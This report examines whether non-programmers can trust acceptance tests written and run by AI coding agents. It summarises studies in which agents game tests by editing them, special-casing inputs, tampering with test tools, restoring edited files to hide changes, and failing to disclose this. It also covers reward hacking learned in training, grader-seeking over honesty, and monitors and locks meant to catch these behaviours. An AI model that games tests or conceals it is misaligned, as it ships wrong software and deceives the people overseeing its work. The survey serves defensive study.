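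Their distrust would be reasonable. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that users of such tests have to check whether the tests capture what they meant as well as whether the code works. The paper calls this a "lateral shift, not reduction" in mental effort, but it argues for a research programme and does not measure that effort.

The expert's motives may have changed more than the work of writing and reading tests has. Shore's customers could ignore the tests because a team of professionals would deliver the software anyway and take the blame if it failed. A nurse manager who commissions a payroll tool from an agent has no such team, and will have to answer to the nurses if the pay is wrong. That is a reason to expect more interest in checking the software than Shore saw, but she could check it without writing or reading scenarios. She could open the program and look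 at a few payslips, and Shore's customers were willing to do that kind of checking.

### How researchers check AI-written code

The closest evidence on what people with a stake in the result do comes from scientists. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts that researchers wrote in July and August 2025. Each account described one task the researcher had used an AI tool for and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. Many mentioned more than one check.

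| Check mentioned | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other visual output | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague to review it | 2.0% |

"Ran the code" covers everything from seeing no error to trying the code on real data. O'Brien and colleagues also put phrases such as "I tested it" in that row and counted a test suite only where the account clearly described one, so the 2.8 percent is a minimum. Some people will have left out checks they made, and others may have exaggerated their care, since the survey asked them to describe it themselves.

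A few respondents did by hand what an acceptance test does. One researcher made two small data files for which the right answer was easy to work out and ran the code on both. A Given-When-Then scenario uses the same idea, but the researcher apparently saw no need to write the check in a form that a computer could repeat. Checking once by hand is sensible for a plot that someone needs once, but it can't show whether payroll software still works after each of an agent's many revisions.

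O'Brien and colleagues detected no connection between respondents' confidence in their own evaluation and which checks they reported or how many. That confidence rose with respondents' confidence in the AI tool and in their ability to do the task without it. The researchers point out that short written accounts are a coarse measure and may hide a real connection. Even so, an expert's report of having checked a program and feeling sure of it is poor evidence of how they checked it.

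These respondents are domain experts, but they also program. Their median experience was six years, and 84 percent wrote code at least once a week. They could read and repair the tool's output and write automated tests. Most used a chatbot for limited jobs, such as merging two tables or correcting a plot, and few had an agent that could build a whole application and write its tests.

Non-programmers might use acceptance tests more than these researchers did because they cannot read the code instead, or less because they have never heard of such tests. Among the respondents, years of programming experience had almost no relation to the number of checks reported, but they all program, so the comparison cannot show what happens among people with no experience. One researcher was in a position close to the nurse manager's, using a function whose mathematics they did not fully understand and felt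 they did not need to. They built a set of tests and accepted the function when it returned the results they expected.

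## Studies of scenarios and step definitions written by AI

A domain expert without a programmer will probably let an AI draft the scenarios and has to let it write the step definitions. The AI then translates the expert's intention into sentences and those sentences into code, and the expert can read only the sentences. Researchers have studied both translations, but mostly with judges from software backgrounds and with models that newer ones have surpassed.

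### From a request to scenarios

Law is a convenient subject for testing how well AI drafts scenarios, because the intention is already written down. In *From Law to Gherkin*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each turn 30 provisions of Canadian food-safety law into Gherkin, which gave 60 sets of scenarios. Ten software engineering students who knew Gherkin each rated 12 sets, so every set had two raters. They scored five criteria on five-point scales, without a reference answer to compare with.

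| Criterion | Top rating | Top two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 90% | 100% |
| Relevance | 75% | 95% |
| Completeness | 75% | 94% |
| One purpose per scenario | 82% | 93% |
| Time saved | 68% | 92% |

None of the reviewers found a set of scenarios hard to understand, but in a quarter of their judgements they found something missing, usually a small detail. Of the 30 comments on completeness, 25 described an omission, such as a clause of the law or a type of meat. One provision generally requires labels on foreign-made food that name a Canadian company to put the words "Imported by" or "Imported for" before the name, in English and French. The drafted scenario checked only that the label gave the company's name and place of business, so a label without the required words would pass.

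The models also invented requirements. Inspectors must work out the quantity of a packaged liquid as if it were at 20 °C. One draft added a scenario in which the software shows a warning at any other temperature and refuses to record the measurement. Both raters objected, but an agent told to make every scenario pass would have built this behaviour. Hassani and colleagues still consider omissions the greater danger. Reviewers expect an AI to invent things, so they look out for it, but if the scenarios omit a rule, the software can pass every test and still break the law.

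The raters could compare each draft with the text of the law. A nurse manager who keeps some of the overtime rules in her head has no such text for those rules, and people are poor at noticing omissions unaided. Even with the text, both raters agreed on only one of the three sets, out of 60, that were judged unworkable in practice.

Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) counted omissions more directly in *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted acceptance tests for 101 web applications from short descriptions, and a second model checked the drafts against 647 tests people had written for the same applications. The drafts covered 88.9 percent of the human tests. Even with 2,377 drafted tests, at least one human test was missing for 45 of the applications. Many of the missing tests concerned details the descriptions did not state, such as whether a change was still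 there after the user saved it.

Fuller requests should help models write better scenarios. *Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models* (Rathnayake, Shahin and Abaei, 2026) tested models on 500 real requests from a company that sells software for managing marketing material. Each request had a one-sentence user story ("As a content manager, I want…") and a longer description. When the models received only the user story, the average score of their scenarios fell by 0.8 to 1.3 points out of 5.

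An AI judge gave those scores, and it was inconsistent. For the same model and prompt, its average was 3.55 in one experiment and 4.63 in another. The first experiment used only 200 of the 500 requests, but that does not explain the gap, because even perfect scores on the other 300 would have raised the average only to 4.42. The size of the drop is therefore doubtful, though a drop is plausible because a model cannot apply a rule it was never given.

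Six quality-assurance professionals, each with more than ten years' experience, rated 600 of the scenarios. The average ratings were 4.06 for Claude 3, 3.79 for GPT-4 and 3.39 for Gemini, but a different pair rated each model, so part of the difference may come from the raters. The prompt asked for only one scenario, about the most important case in which everything goes right, so high ratings do not show that a model would have covered the case of the nurse with three 12-hour days.

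An AI told to include failure or borderline cases may still omit them. In *Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin* (Siddeeq, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026), the prompt told GPT-4o mini to include at least one such case in every group of scenarios. A keyword search found one in 67 percent of the groups on average, ranging from 29 percent for a networking service to 100 percent for a password manager, although searching for words such as "invalid" will miss some cases. With a plainer prompt that lacked this instruction, the figure was 81 percent. Four researchers still rated the first prompt's drafts as more complete, at 4.31 out of 5 against 3.50. Those drafts contained 119 scenarios, compared with 71 from the plainer prompt, so the raters may have given more weight to the number of scenarios than to missing failure cases.

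Drafts can also include cases that people have missed. *Acceptance Test Generation with Large Language Models* (Ferreira, Viegas and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month trial of a drafting tool at an automotive software company. Staff used the tool 166 times and left feedback 65 times, of which 62 were favourable. One user reported that a draft had included an error case nobody had considered, and that the team had designed an error screen as a result.

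### Rules that must fit every case

A scenario gives the right result for one case. *CODESPECBENCH* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the harder task of writing code that decides, for any input, whether a program's result is acceptable. Such a specification can fail by rejecting right results or accepting wrong ones. For example, the rule "pay is never less than the hours times the hourly rate" accepts every correct payslip, but it also accepts 1,320 dollars for the nurse's 44-hour week, which includes no overtime premium.

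GPT-5 mini did best on 2,494 short programming tasks. Its specifications accepted every valid test in 82 percent of tasks and rejected every invalid one in 60 percent, but did both in only 47 percent. Most models also tended to write specifications that were too loose. On 500 problems from real software projects, the best result was 20.2 percent, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models' specifications more often rejected correct behaviour. The same model could fix 77 percent of those problems, so writing working code was evidently much easier for it than specifying correct behaviour.

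The marking was strict, since one mistake in more than 200 tests could fail a specification for a short task. About half of the errors on those tasks concerned which inputs a program should accept, which seldom matters in a scenario about pay. Current models would presumably score much higher. But a rule that is too loose is a worse error for a domain expert than one that is too strict, because it lets a wrong result pass without warning, whereas a strict rule fails a correct result and somebody investigates.

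### From sentences to code

Ferreira and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo turn 50 scenarios for an online shop into executable tests, and checked each one by hand.

| Outcome | Tests |
|---|---|
| Matched the scenario | 30 |
| Needed more information about the product | 12 |
| Needed a correction of less than one line | 4 |
| Not worth repairing | 4 |

With the extra information and the small corrections, 46 of the 50 tests became usable. All 50 were valid code from the start and had detailed comments in plain language. A domain expert who read only the comments would therefore have had little reason to trust the 30 good tests more than the other 20. Ferreira and colleagues say that developers must review the generated code.

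Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Bridging Behavior and Implementation*, studied step definitions written in Java. Their system, AutoGlue, uses GPT-5 mini to interpret a step, look up similar steps and relevant code in the project, and write the definition. They tested it on 1,307 steps from eight open-source projects, and an AI judge compared each result with what the projects' programmers had written. The judge classed 46.1 percent as usable without changes, 35.0 percent as needing minor repairs and 18.9 percent as unusable. The last figure may be too low, because in a sample of 120, people classed 28 as unusable and the AI judge classed 20.

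If faults were independent, a scenario with three steps would have about a 10 percent chance of needing no repairs to its three definitions. But every definition matched its sentence, so Cucumber would never have marked a step yellow for "undefined", the one warning about step definitions that an expert could recognise.

The most common repairable fault was a missing action, found in 18 percent of all the definitions. If a When step doesn't press "Save", a later step will probably fail, but if a Then step leaves out its comparison, the scenario passes. Shi and colleagues compared the code without running it, so their figures do not show how many of the faults would have made a step fail.

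A coding agent would normally run the scenarios and repair whatever fails. This should remove many of the faults that make steps fail, but the agent gets no signal of a fault that lets a step pass. After the repairs, there are probably fewer faulty step definitions, and most of those that remain have faults that a domain expert cannot see.

Tests that check nothing can be common. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined tests that a small open-weight model wrote for its own bug fixes. The median test contained no assertions, the lines that raise an error when a result is wrong, though such a test may still print output that is useful to the agent. After training that rewarded the model for tests that caught faulty programs, the median rose to 11 assertions, and the share of wrong fixes its tests accepted fell from 30 to 12.6 percent. Better training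 can evidently reduce the problem, but an expert cannot tell from a pass report how well a particular agent writes tests.

### Making a scenario fail on purpose

In the nurse-pay scenario, one wrong word is enough to disable the check:

```
Then('her gross pay is {int} dollars', function (expected) {
  assert.ok(this.pay, expected)
})
```

The correct version uses `assert.equal`, which compares the two amounts. `assert.ok` only checks that the first value is not zero or empty, and it treats the second as the text of an error message. With `assert.ok`, the step would pass for 1,380 dollars, 1,320 or 5, and the sentence "her gross pay is 1380 dollars" would be the same in both versions.

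The nurse manager can discover this by changing 1380 to 1381 in the scenario and running it again. If the step still passes, it is not checking the exact amount. The change should be small, because a step definition that accepts any amount within 5 dollars would fail at 2000 and so appear to work. She should run the altered scenario herself, since an agent told to make every scenario pass might change the payroll program to return 1381. She should also check that the error message mentions both amounts, because a lost database connection would make the step fail too.

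Changing the expected amount does not expose every fault. Step definitions might ignore the hourly rate in the scenario and always use 30 dollars. They might even calculate the pay themselves and never run the payroll program. Two further trials can reveal these faults. The manager can raise the rate to 31 dollars and leave the expected pay at 1,380, or have the agent write the step definitions first and run the scenario before the program can pay overtime. The scenario ought to fail in all three trials, so a pass means that something is wrong:

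| What the step definitions do | Expected pay raised to $1,381 | Rate raised to $31 | Run before overtime exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the pay correctly | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Use `ok` instead of `equal` | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Accept any amount within $5 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Always use a rate of $30 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Calculate the pay themselves | Fails | Fails | Passes |

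None of these trials would expose a hook that sets the overtime threshold only during tests. They also work best for amounts, dates and names. For a sentence such as "Then the payslip stays closed", the manager would have to write the opposite sentence and the agent would have to write a new step definition for it, so the result would show little about the original one.

The trials with numbers need no judgement, so a computer could add one to each expected amount in turn and list the scenarios that still pass. This is a form of mutation testing that plants the fault in the scenario instead of the program. The expert would have to repeat the trials whenever the agent changed a step definition, whether to repair it or, in the worst case, to get around the test.

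None of these studies tried such checks with domain experts, but Mohsin and colleagues used a version of the third trial with agents. Their software ran each test on the program with and without the repair, and gave no credit to a test that passed both times. A search that relied on this and other checks solved 52.8 percent of 500 programming problems. Attempting every problem eight times solved 46.8 percent and took about twice as many steps.

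### Better software and better evidence

Tests therefore help the agent, and the web-application study measures how much. Liang and colleagues had agents build 20 applications. In the baseline condition, the agent received the request and the acceptance tests but no tools for running them in a browser. In the other three conditions, a testing agent clicked through the finished pages and reported failures, and the building agent made repairs. These three differed in how tightly the system controlled the order of work. The scores are the percentage of tests passed at the end, with half marks for partial passes.

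| Building agent | Received the tests | Could also run them and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8 | 83.2 to 91.5 |
| Simple agent with MiniMax M3 | 65.1 | 80.9 to 87.3 |
| OpenCode with MiniMax M3 | 72.0 | 88.8 to 89.2 |
| Simple agent with Qwen3.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 to 79.8 |
| The same, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as tester | 75.0 | 81.8 to 84.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained between 15.5 and 23.7 percentage points. Qwen3.5 improved little or got worse when it did its own testing, because it often treated its own failed clicks as faults in the application and then changed things that were not broken. It improved with a more reliable tester.

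The final score came from the same human-written tests that the agents had received at the start. The gain is still real, because a working login improves an application even if the agent had seen the login test. But the study did not measure how the applications behaved in cases that no test described. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 built the applications, it also tested them during development and scored them at the end, so any misjudgement it repeated could have raised the score. Such misjudgements cannot explain the whole gain, because MiniMax M3 did its own testing and gained nearly as much under the same scorer.

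Tests can improve software even when they are too poor to judge it by. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the open-weight model Qwen3 32B wrote fully correct specifications for fewer than one in five of the short tasks. Yet using its specifications to choose among the model's ten attempts at each task raised the share of correct programs from 71.2 to 73.9 percent. An agent benefits from a test that occasionally finds a real fault, but an expert judging the program needs a test that a wrong program would probably fail. Repairing the program until it passes a test makes that test much weaker evidence that the program is correct.

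A testing agent like the one in the web-application study might also make step definitions unnecessary, since a model reads each test and tries it in the browser. Liang and colleagues checked the agent on ten small applications and a broken copy of each. It never passed a broken application in 20 trials, but it wrongly failed a correct one in 5 of 20, once because the test mentioned an "add button" and the button was labelled "+". False alarms are much safer for an expert than false passes. But the planted faults were obvious, such as a missing button or a calculator that subtracted when it should have added. Even if they had been a random sample of real faults, 20 trials without a false pass would be compatible with missing up to 14 percent of such faults.

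Three professional developers then each built the same application twice, once with this system and once without it. Without it, they spent an average of 4.7 minutes per session trying the software and telling the agent what to correct. With it, their only work was revising the drafted tests at the start, and all three were pleased with the result. Liang and colleagues recorded the developers' time and prompts, but not the faults left in the applications the developers accepted.

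## Measurements of coding agents that game their tests

When a scenario fails, a coding agent can correct the program or game the test. The main forms of test gaming are changing the test, adding code that handles only the tested case, and interfering with how the testing tool compares and reports results. Since 2025, several groups have measured how often agents game tests, mostly on programming puzzles and repairs to open-source software.

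### One mistyped amount

Suppose the nurse manager writes 1830 instead of 1380 in the scenario about four 8-hour days and one 12-hour day. She has also told the agent in words that hours beyond 40 in a week earn time and a half, and her other scenarios follow that rule. A correct payroll program would fail the scenario with the wrong amount. The agent would help her most by stopping to ask about it.

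An agent trying to pass every scenario could also change the expected amount, remove the check, make the program return a value that the check accepts as equal to anything, or alter the testing tool so that it skips the scenario.

The agent could also write an exception for the scenario's exact input. The program would pay 1,830 dollars to a nurse on 30 dollars an hour who works exactly those five shifts, and follow the overtime rule in every other week. The scenario and its step definition would be unchanged and the pass report would be accurate, but the first nurse to work that week would be overpaid by 450 dollars. A broader exception could do more damage. If the program added 450 dollars to the pay for every week with exactly one 12-hour day, the scenario would still pass, and even a programmer might mistake the exception for hospital policy.

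### Tests that contradict the task

A passed test does not show whether the agent did the task or gamed the test. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) addressed this in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests wrong on purpose. They took 103 puzzles and 349 repair tasks from two established collections and had an AI model alter the tests. In one version of each task, the model changed a single expected answer, much like the mistyped 1830. In the other, it added a test that contradicted an existing one. No program that follows the written task can pass either version, so an agent that passes must have violated the written task.

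The agents could read and edit the tests and try again after a failure. They were instructed to put the written task ahead of the tests, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. On repair tasks where one expected answer in the tests had been changed, GPT-5 still passed 76 percent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 54 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 48 percent. On repair tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54 percent, Opus 4.1 50 percent and OpenAI's o3 49 percent. GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of the puzzles with one changed answer.

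On the contradictory repair tasks, editing the tests was the main method in at least 79 percent of violations by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases for particular inputs, changed how the program compared values, and kept count of earlier calls so that the same call could return two different results. Agents gamed the tests more often on tasks whose original versions were easy, so difficulty does not explain the behaviour.

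### What lowered the rates

Zhong and colleagues then varied the instructions and gave agents a way to hand a faulty task back to a person. Both changes had large effects on OpenAI's models when the tests contradicted each other:

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones (puzzles) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones (puzzles) | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
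| Option to stop and call a person (repairs) | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a person (repairs) | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions were to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is close to the instructions in the proposal for domain experts. Strict wording helped much less on the repair tasks, where GPT-5's rate of gaming the tests was 66 percent with looser instructions and 54 percent with strict ones. The option to stop reduced gaming much less for Opus 4.1 than for the OpenAI models.

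Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero, but the agents then completed fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only was a compromise that restored performance on those tasks and stopped the agents from editing the tests. Blocking edits worked especially well against Opus 4.1, but agents could still special-case inputs or interfere with comparisons.

Letting agents see their failures and try again, which the proposal depends on, slightly increased gaming. Averaged over all models, the rate of gaming rose from 33 to 38 percent on the contradictory tasks, and the pass rate on the original repair tasks rose from 80 to 83 percent.

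### Problems that agents could solve

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured gaming on 154 hard puzzles, nearly all of which had an honest solution. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the tests and the script that ran them, and could edit both. The researchers held out 30 percent of each puzzle's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents.

Nine of the puzzles turned out to be ambiguous. Their tests accepted only one of several right answers, or contradicted the written problem. The table gives the number of solutions of each kind:

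| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 clear puzzles: wrote in the tested answers | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 145 clear puzzles: changed the test files | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 145 clear puzzles: used a method that works only for some inputs | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 9 ambiguous puzzles: wrote in the tested answers | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Outright gaming was rare on the clear puzzles and common on the ambiguous ones. The programs in the third row are harder to classify. One computed the right answers for small inputs but returned a fixed answer for large ones, which Gabor and colleagues call misaligned but not blatant gaming. A payroll program of this kind might get ordinary weeks right but pay a standard amount for anything over 60 hours, so nurses who worked longer weeks could be paid wrongly whether or not the researchers called it gaming.

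Held-out tests detected gaming imperfectly. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of them were gaming and three used a partial method, but four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's partial methods passed all the visible and held-out tests. When GPT-5 judged the finished code, it raised one false alarm on the clear puzzles and, as far as the researchers know, missed nothing. The researchers concluded that held-out tests improved detection only minimally.

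That conclusion is about whether an agent gamed its tests, but a domain expert mainly needs to know whether the program is wrong. The four honest failures count against held-out tests as a detector of gaming, but they would have been useful warnings to her. She can also write held-out cases herself, whereas she has to trust a judge's reading of the code.

### Agents in late 2026

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave ImpossibleBench's puzzles to three newer Claude models. They could edit the tests, but every pass in the table came from special-casing:

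| Model | One changed answer | Contradictory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

A single exception cannot satisfy two tests that require different results for the same input, which explains the second column. If these models behave the same way with scenarios, two contradictory scenarios would probably leave a red step for the nurse manager to investigate. The mistyped 1830 is more dangerous because a model can hide it with a single exception.

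Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated 60 of the tasks with one changed answer:

| What the added sentence said | Tasks gamed, of 60 |
|---|---|
| No added sentence | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

Sonnet's success on the original puzzles hardly changed. The gaming also did not move to a second workspace that Ghosh offered the model and falsely described as unrecorded. A nurse manager could easily add an instruction against gaming, but Ghosh tried each idea in only one wording and on one model. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports a smaller effect on other impossible coding problems, where such an instruction lowered Claude Mythos Preview's gaming rate from 37.5 to 20 percent.

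The sentence has to be there from the start, because 16 of the 55 violations Ghosh examined were already in the first version of the program, before the agent had run any tests. Long runs of failures were no more common before a violation than in other attempts. The agents apparently read the tests, saw the odd answer and wrote an exception for it.

OpenAI has reported a large improvement on a related problem, whether models keep to their permitted scope. When a task was difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 percent of cases. An agent that keeps to its scope can still game tests, because it can special-case a payslip without leaving its own folder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

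### Asking the agent, or another AI

Sonnet and Opus almost never volunteered what they had done, and in 52 violations neither mentioned the special case while it worked. But when Ghosh asked for a final report on what the agent had changed, why, and anything the user should know, all 55 reports disclosed it. People who do not program can ask for such a report and understand an answer such as "I hard-coded one test input".

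The UK's AI Security Institute had less success getting models to report rule-breaking. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models had to find hidden text by breaking into simulated computer systems. Every model tried to break the rules at least sometimes. When asked, models did not reliably report these attempts, and they often described a forbidden action as allowed. Those tasks involved many actions and more complicated rules, whereas each of Ghosh's agents had one plain exception to report.

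An expert should still ask the agent whether it special-cased any tests, but an answer of "none" may be weak evidence. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the odds that a program was correct rather than special-cased were 16 to 1, no matter how many visible scenarios passed. If agents disclosed half of their special cases, an agent's report of none would raise those odds only to 32 to 1.

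A second AI system that reads the code or the record of the agent's work is another option. Its success has varied with the size of the software:

| Study | Material | Gaming detected |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Puzzles | 86–89% |
| ImpossibleBench | Repairs across several files | 42–65% |
| Truthgate | Puzzles | 55 of 55 |

On the repair tasks, some agents gave plausible reasons for following the wrong test. One wrote that it was keeping the software compatible with older versions, and the judge accepted this. Newer judges would presumably do better, but payroll has many real exceptions for public holidays, night shifts and particular contracts, so a judge that does not know the ward's rules may not spot an invented one.

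The judge also needs a record that the agent cannot alter. In a scripted demonstration, Ghosh showed that rewriting one file could hide forbidden actions from a simple stand-in for a judge. Sonnet never touched that file in 40 trials. An expert who relied strictly on acceptance tests alone would have neither an AI judge nor the agent's final report.

### How training on test results can teach gaming

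Companies improve coding agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kind of behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader only runs tests, a program written to handle only the tested inputs gets the same score as a correct one.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an easy task. Sixty are correct, five special-case the tests and 35 fail. Gaming accounts for 5 percent of all attempts but 8 percent of those that earn a reward. On a hard task with five correct attempts, five special-cased ones and 90 failures, gaming accounts for half of the rewarded attempts. A model that learned only by imitating its rewarded attempts would therefore learn gaming mostly from tasks it could rarely solve.

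Coding agents can learn to game tests without anyone deliberately rewarding it. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a trait became more common when it was correlated with reward, even though the reward did not depend on the trait. A trait that appeared in none of the attempts could not spread. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased specification gaming in full-sized models.

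*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen models, shows what this can do to a coding model. The team trained it on software repairs, with and without a monitor that looked for shortcuts in the record of each attempt and reduced the reward when it found one. These are the averages over three sets of test problems:

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
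|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total, the sum of the first two rows, was higher for the model that took more shortcuts, so somebody who saw only pass reports would have chosen the worse model. The team used the same monitor to help train the model and then to evaluate it, so some shortcuts that the monitor could not recognise may remain. To reduce that risk, the team had an AI reviewer look for new kinds of shortcut during training and added those it found to the monitor's list.

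Some of the shortcuts involved finding a published fix, which an agent could not do for one ward's payroll, but others could occur in any project. In a separate review of a model's training attempts, *The Verification Horizon* reports code fitted too closely to the visible tests in 30 percent of attempts and tampering with the testing tools in 8 percent. Both kinds of attempt passed less often than average.

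A model could also learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, which is more general than learning a set of tricks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of o3 saved at different stages of training. These versions had received no safety training, so they were not the o3 that OpenAI released.

The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool in a coding task that it could finish only by breaking that promise.

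| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader's wishes rather than the leadership's, and did so much more strongly than the early version. The trend was less clear when the invented documents concerned harmless matters of coding style. Preference for the grader clearly grew on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, but the evidence on the other two was mixed. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to game tests. On one style choice, the grader's supposed preference shifted this version's behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

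These measurements do not show that a released agent would treat a nurse manager's scenarios as its grader. But the scenarios resemble the tests used in training, and under the proposal the agent is told that its work is finished when they pass. An agent that did treat them as its grader would be likely to follow the mistyped 1830 over the overtime rule she explained in words.

### Do impossible tasks exaggerate the problem?

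Most people who commission software do not set impossible tasks, so rates of 40 or 70 percent are a poor guide to an ordinary project. On EvilGenie's clear puzzles, agents gamed the tests outright in about 1 to 2 percent of solutions. Gabor and colleagues add that in many of the ImpossibleBench violations, the agent corrected a faulty test, which the user might have wanted. An agent that changed 1830 to 1380 and told the nurse manager would have helped her, but ImpossibleBench would count the change as a violation.

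Cheating rates on solvable tasks are not always this low. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a range of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In some tasks, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. METR also tried to estimate the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reports that Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate on repair tasks fell from 91 to 82 percent under a stricter testing set-up.

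Domain experts will also set impossible tasks by accident. They mistype amounts, forget to update old scenarios after a rule changes, and approve drafts that contain mistakes. If each expected result had a 2 percent chance of being wrong, a set of 20 scenarios would have a 33 percent chance of containing at least one error. If the agent hid such an error as often as Sonnet 5.5 did on puzzles with one changed answer, about one project in seven would contain a hidden special case. At the rate Ghosh measured after telling Sonnet not to special-case tests, it would be about one in 180. The 2 percent is invented, and agents may behave differently on payroll software than on puzzles, but the calculation shows that even careful experts would run into this problem.

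In one respect, the experts' situation is worse than the one in the experiments. The agents in ImpossibleBench could tell from their written task that the test was wrong, but an agent given only scenarios can compare them only with each other. If the expert also writes out the overtime rule in a sentence, an honest agent has a reason to query the 1830. A program that uses no AI can also search for pairs of scenarios that describe the same situation and event but have different expected results.

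### What a lock prevents and what an expert could notice

Locking the test files stops some forms of gaming, and a domain expert could notice most of the others with a little effort:

| What the agent does | Does a lock on the scenarios and step definitions prevent it? | How a non-programmer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Changes an expected amount | Yes | Compare the scenarios with a saved copy |
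| Deletes a scenario | Yes | Count the scenarios in the report |
| Removes the check from a step definition | Yes, if the check worked when the lock went on | Raise the expected amount by a dollar and see whether the step still passes |
| Makes the program's answer count as equal to any amount | No | The same trial |
| Alters the testing tool so that it always reports a pass | Only if the lock covers the tool | The same trial |
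| Special-cases the tested week | No | Add a similar week with its correct pay |

The lock has to apply when the final tests run. Ghosh found three attempts in which Sonnet edited a test, ran it and restored the original, so the finished files looked untouched. One precaution is to run the final tests on a computer that the agent cannot reach, with the expert's own copy of the scenarios. Few nurse managers could set this up, but a company that sells coding agents could build it in. METR's experience is a reason to keep any held-out scenarios there too.

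Step definitions are harder to lock than scenarios because the agent has to write them. They could be locked after the nurse manager has tried them with deliberately wrong amounts and before the agent starts writing the payroll program.

The manager could detect special-casing by raising the nurse's rate to 31 dollars and entering the correct new pay, 1,426 dollars. A correct program passes, while one that recognises only the original week and otherwise pays the ordinary rate returns 1,364 dollars and fails. Raising only the expected pay, to 1,381 dollars, would not detect special-casing, because the scenario fails whether the program is correct or special-cased to return 1,380.

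Even that trial misses the exception for the mistyped 1830, because the program is right in all the other weeks. The rule that pay never falls when hours rise would catch it, because a nurse who stayed an hour longer would earn $405 less.

Locking the scenarios can make this mistake worse, because the agent can't correct the 1830 and has to either report the problem or write an exception. An expert who locks them should therefore tell the agent that it may stop and hand back any scenario that looks wrong.

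## Measurements of what software gets wrong after passing its tests

An agent that never games a test can still build a payroll program that passes every scenario but pays some nurses the wrong amount, usually because of a specification gap. Researchers have measured the size of such gaps by running further tests on finished programs or asking experienced people to judge the programs.

### Two pay rules in one week

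Suppose the nurse manager's hospital adds 6 dollars an hour for night work. She has one scenario about overtime and another about nights, and both pass. A nurse on 30 dollars an hour then works 40 hours by day and 4 more at night, which neither scenario covers. Programs that pass both scenarios could pay her different amounts:

| How the program treats the 4 extra hours | Pay for those hours | Pay for the week |
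|---|---|---|
| Time and a half on 30 dollars, plus 6 dollars | $204 | $1,404 |
| Time and a half on 36 dollars | $216 | $1,416 |
| Time and a half on 30 dollars, with the night premium forgotten | $180 | $1,380 |

Paying 1,404 or 1,416 dollars could be right, depending on the hospital's rules, and the manager would have to say which. Paying 1,380 would be wrong either way. A scenario for this pair of rules would take her a few minutes, but ten pay rules make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. At five minutes each, the pairs alone would take nearly four hours.

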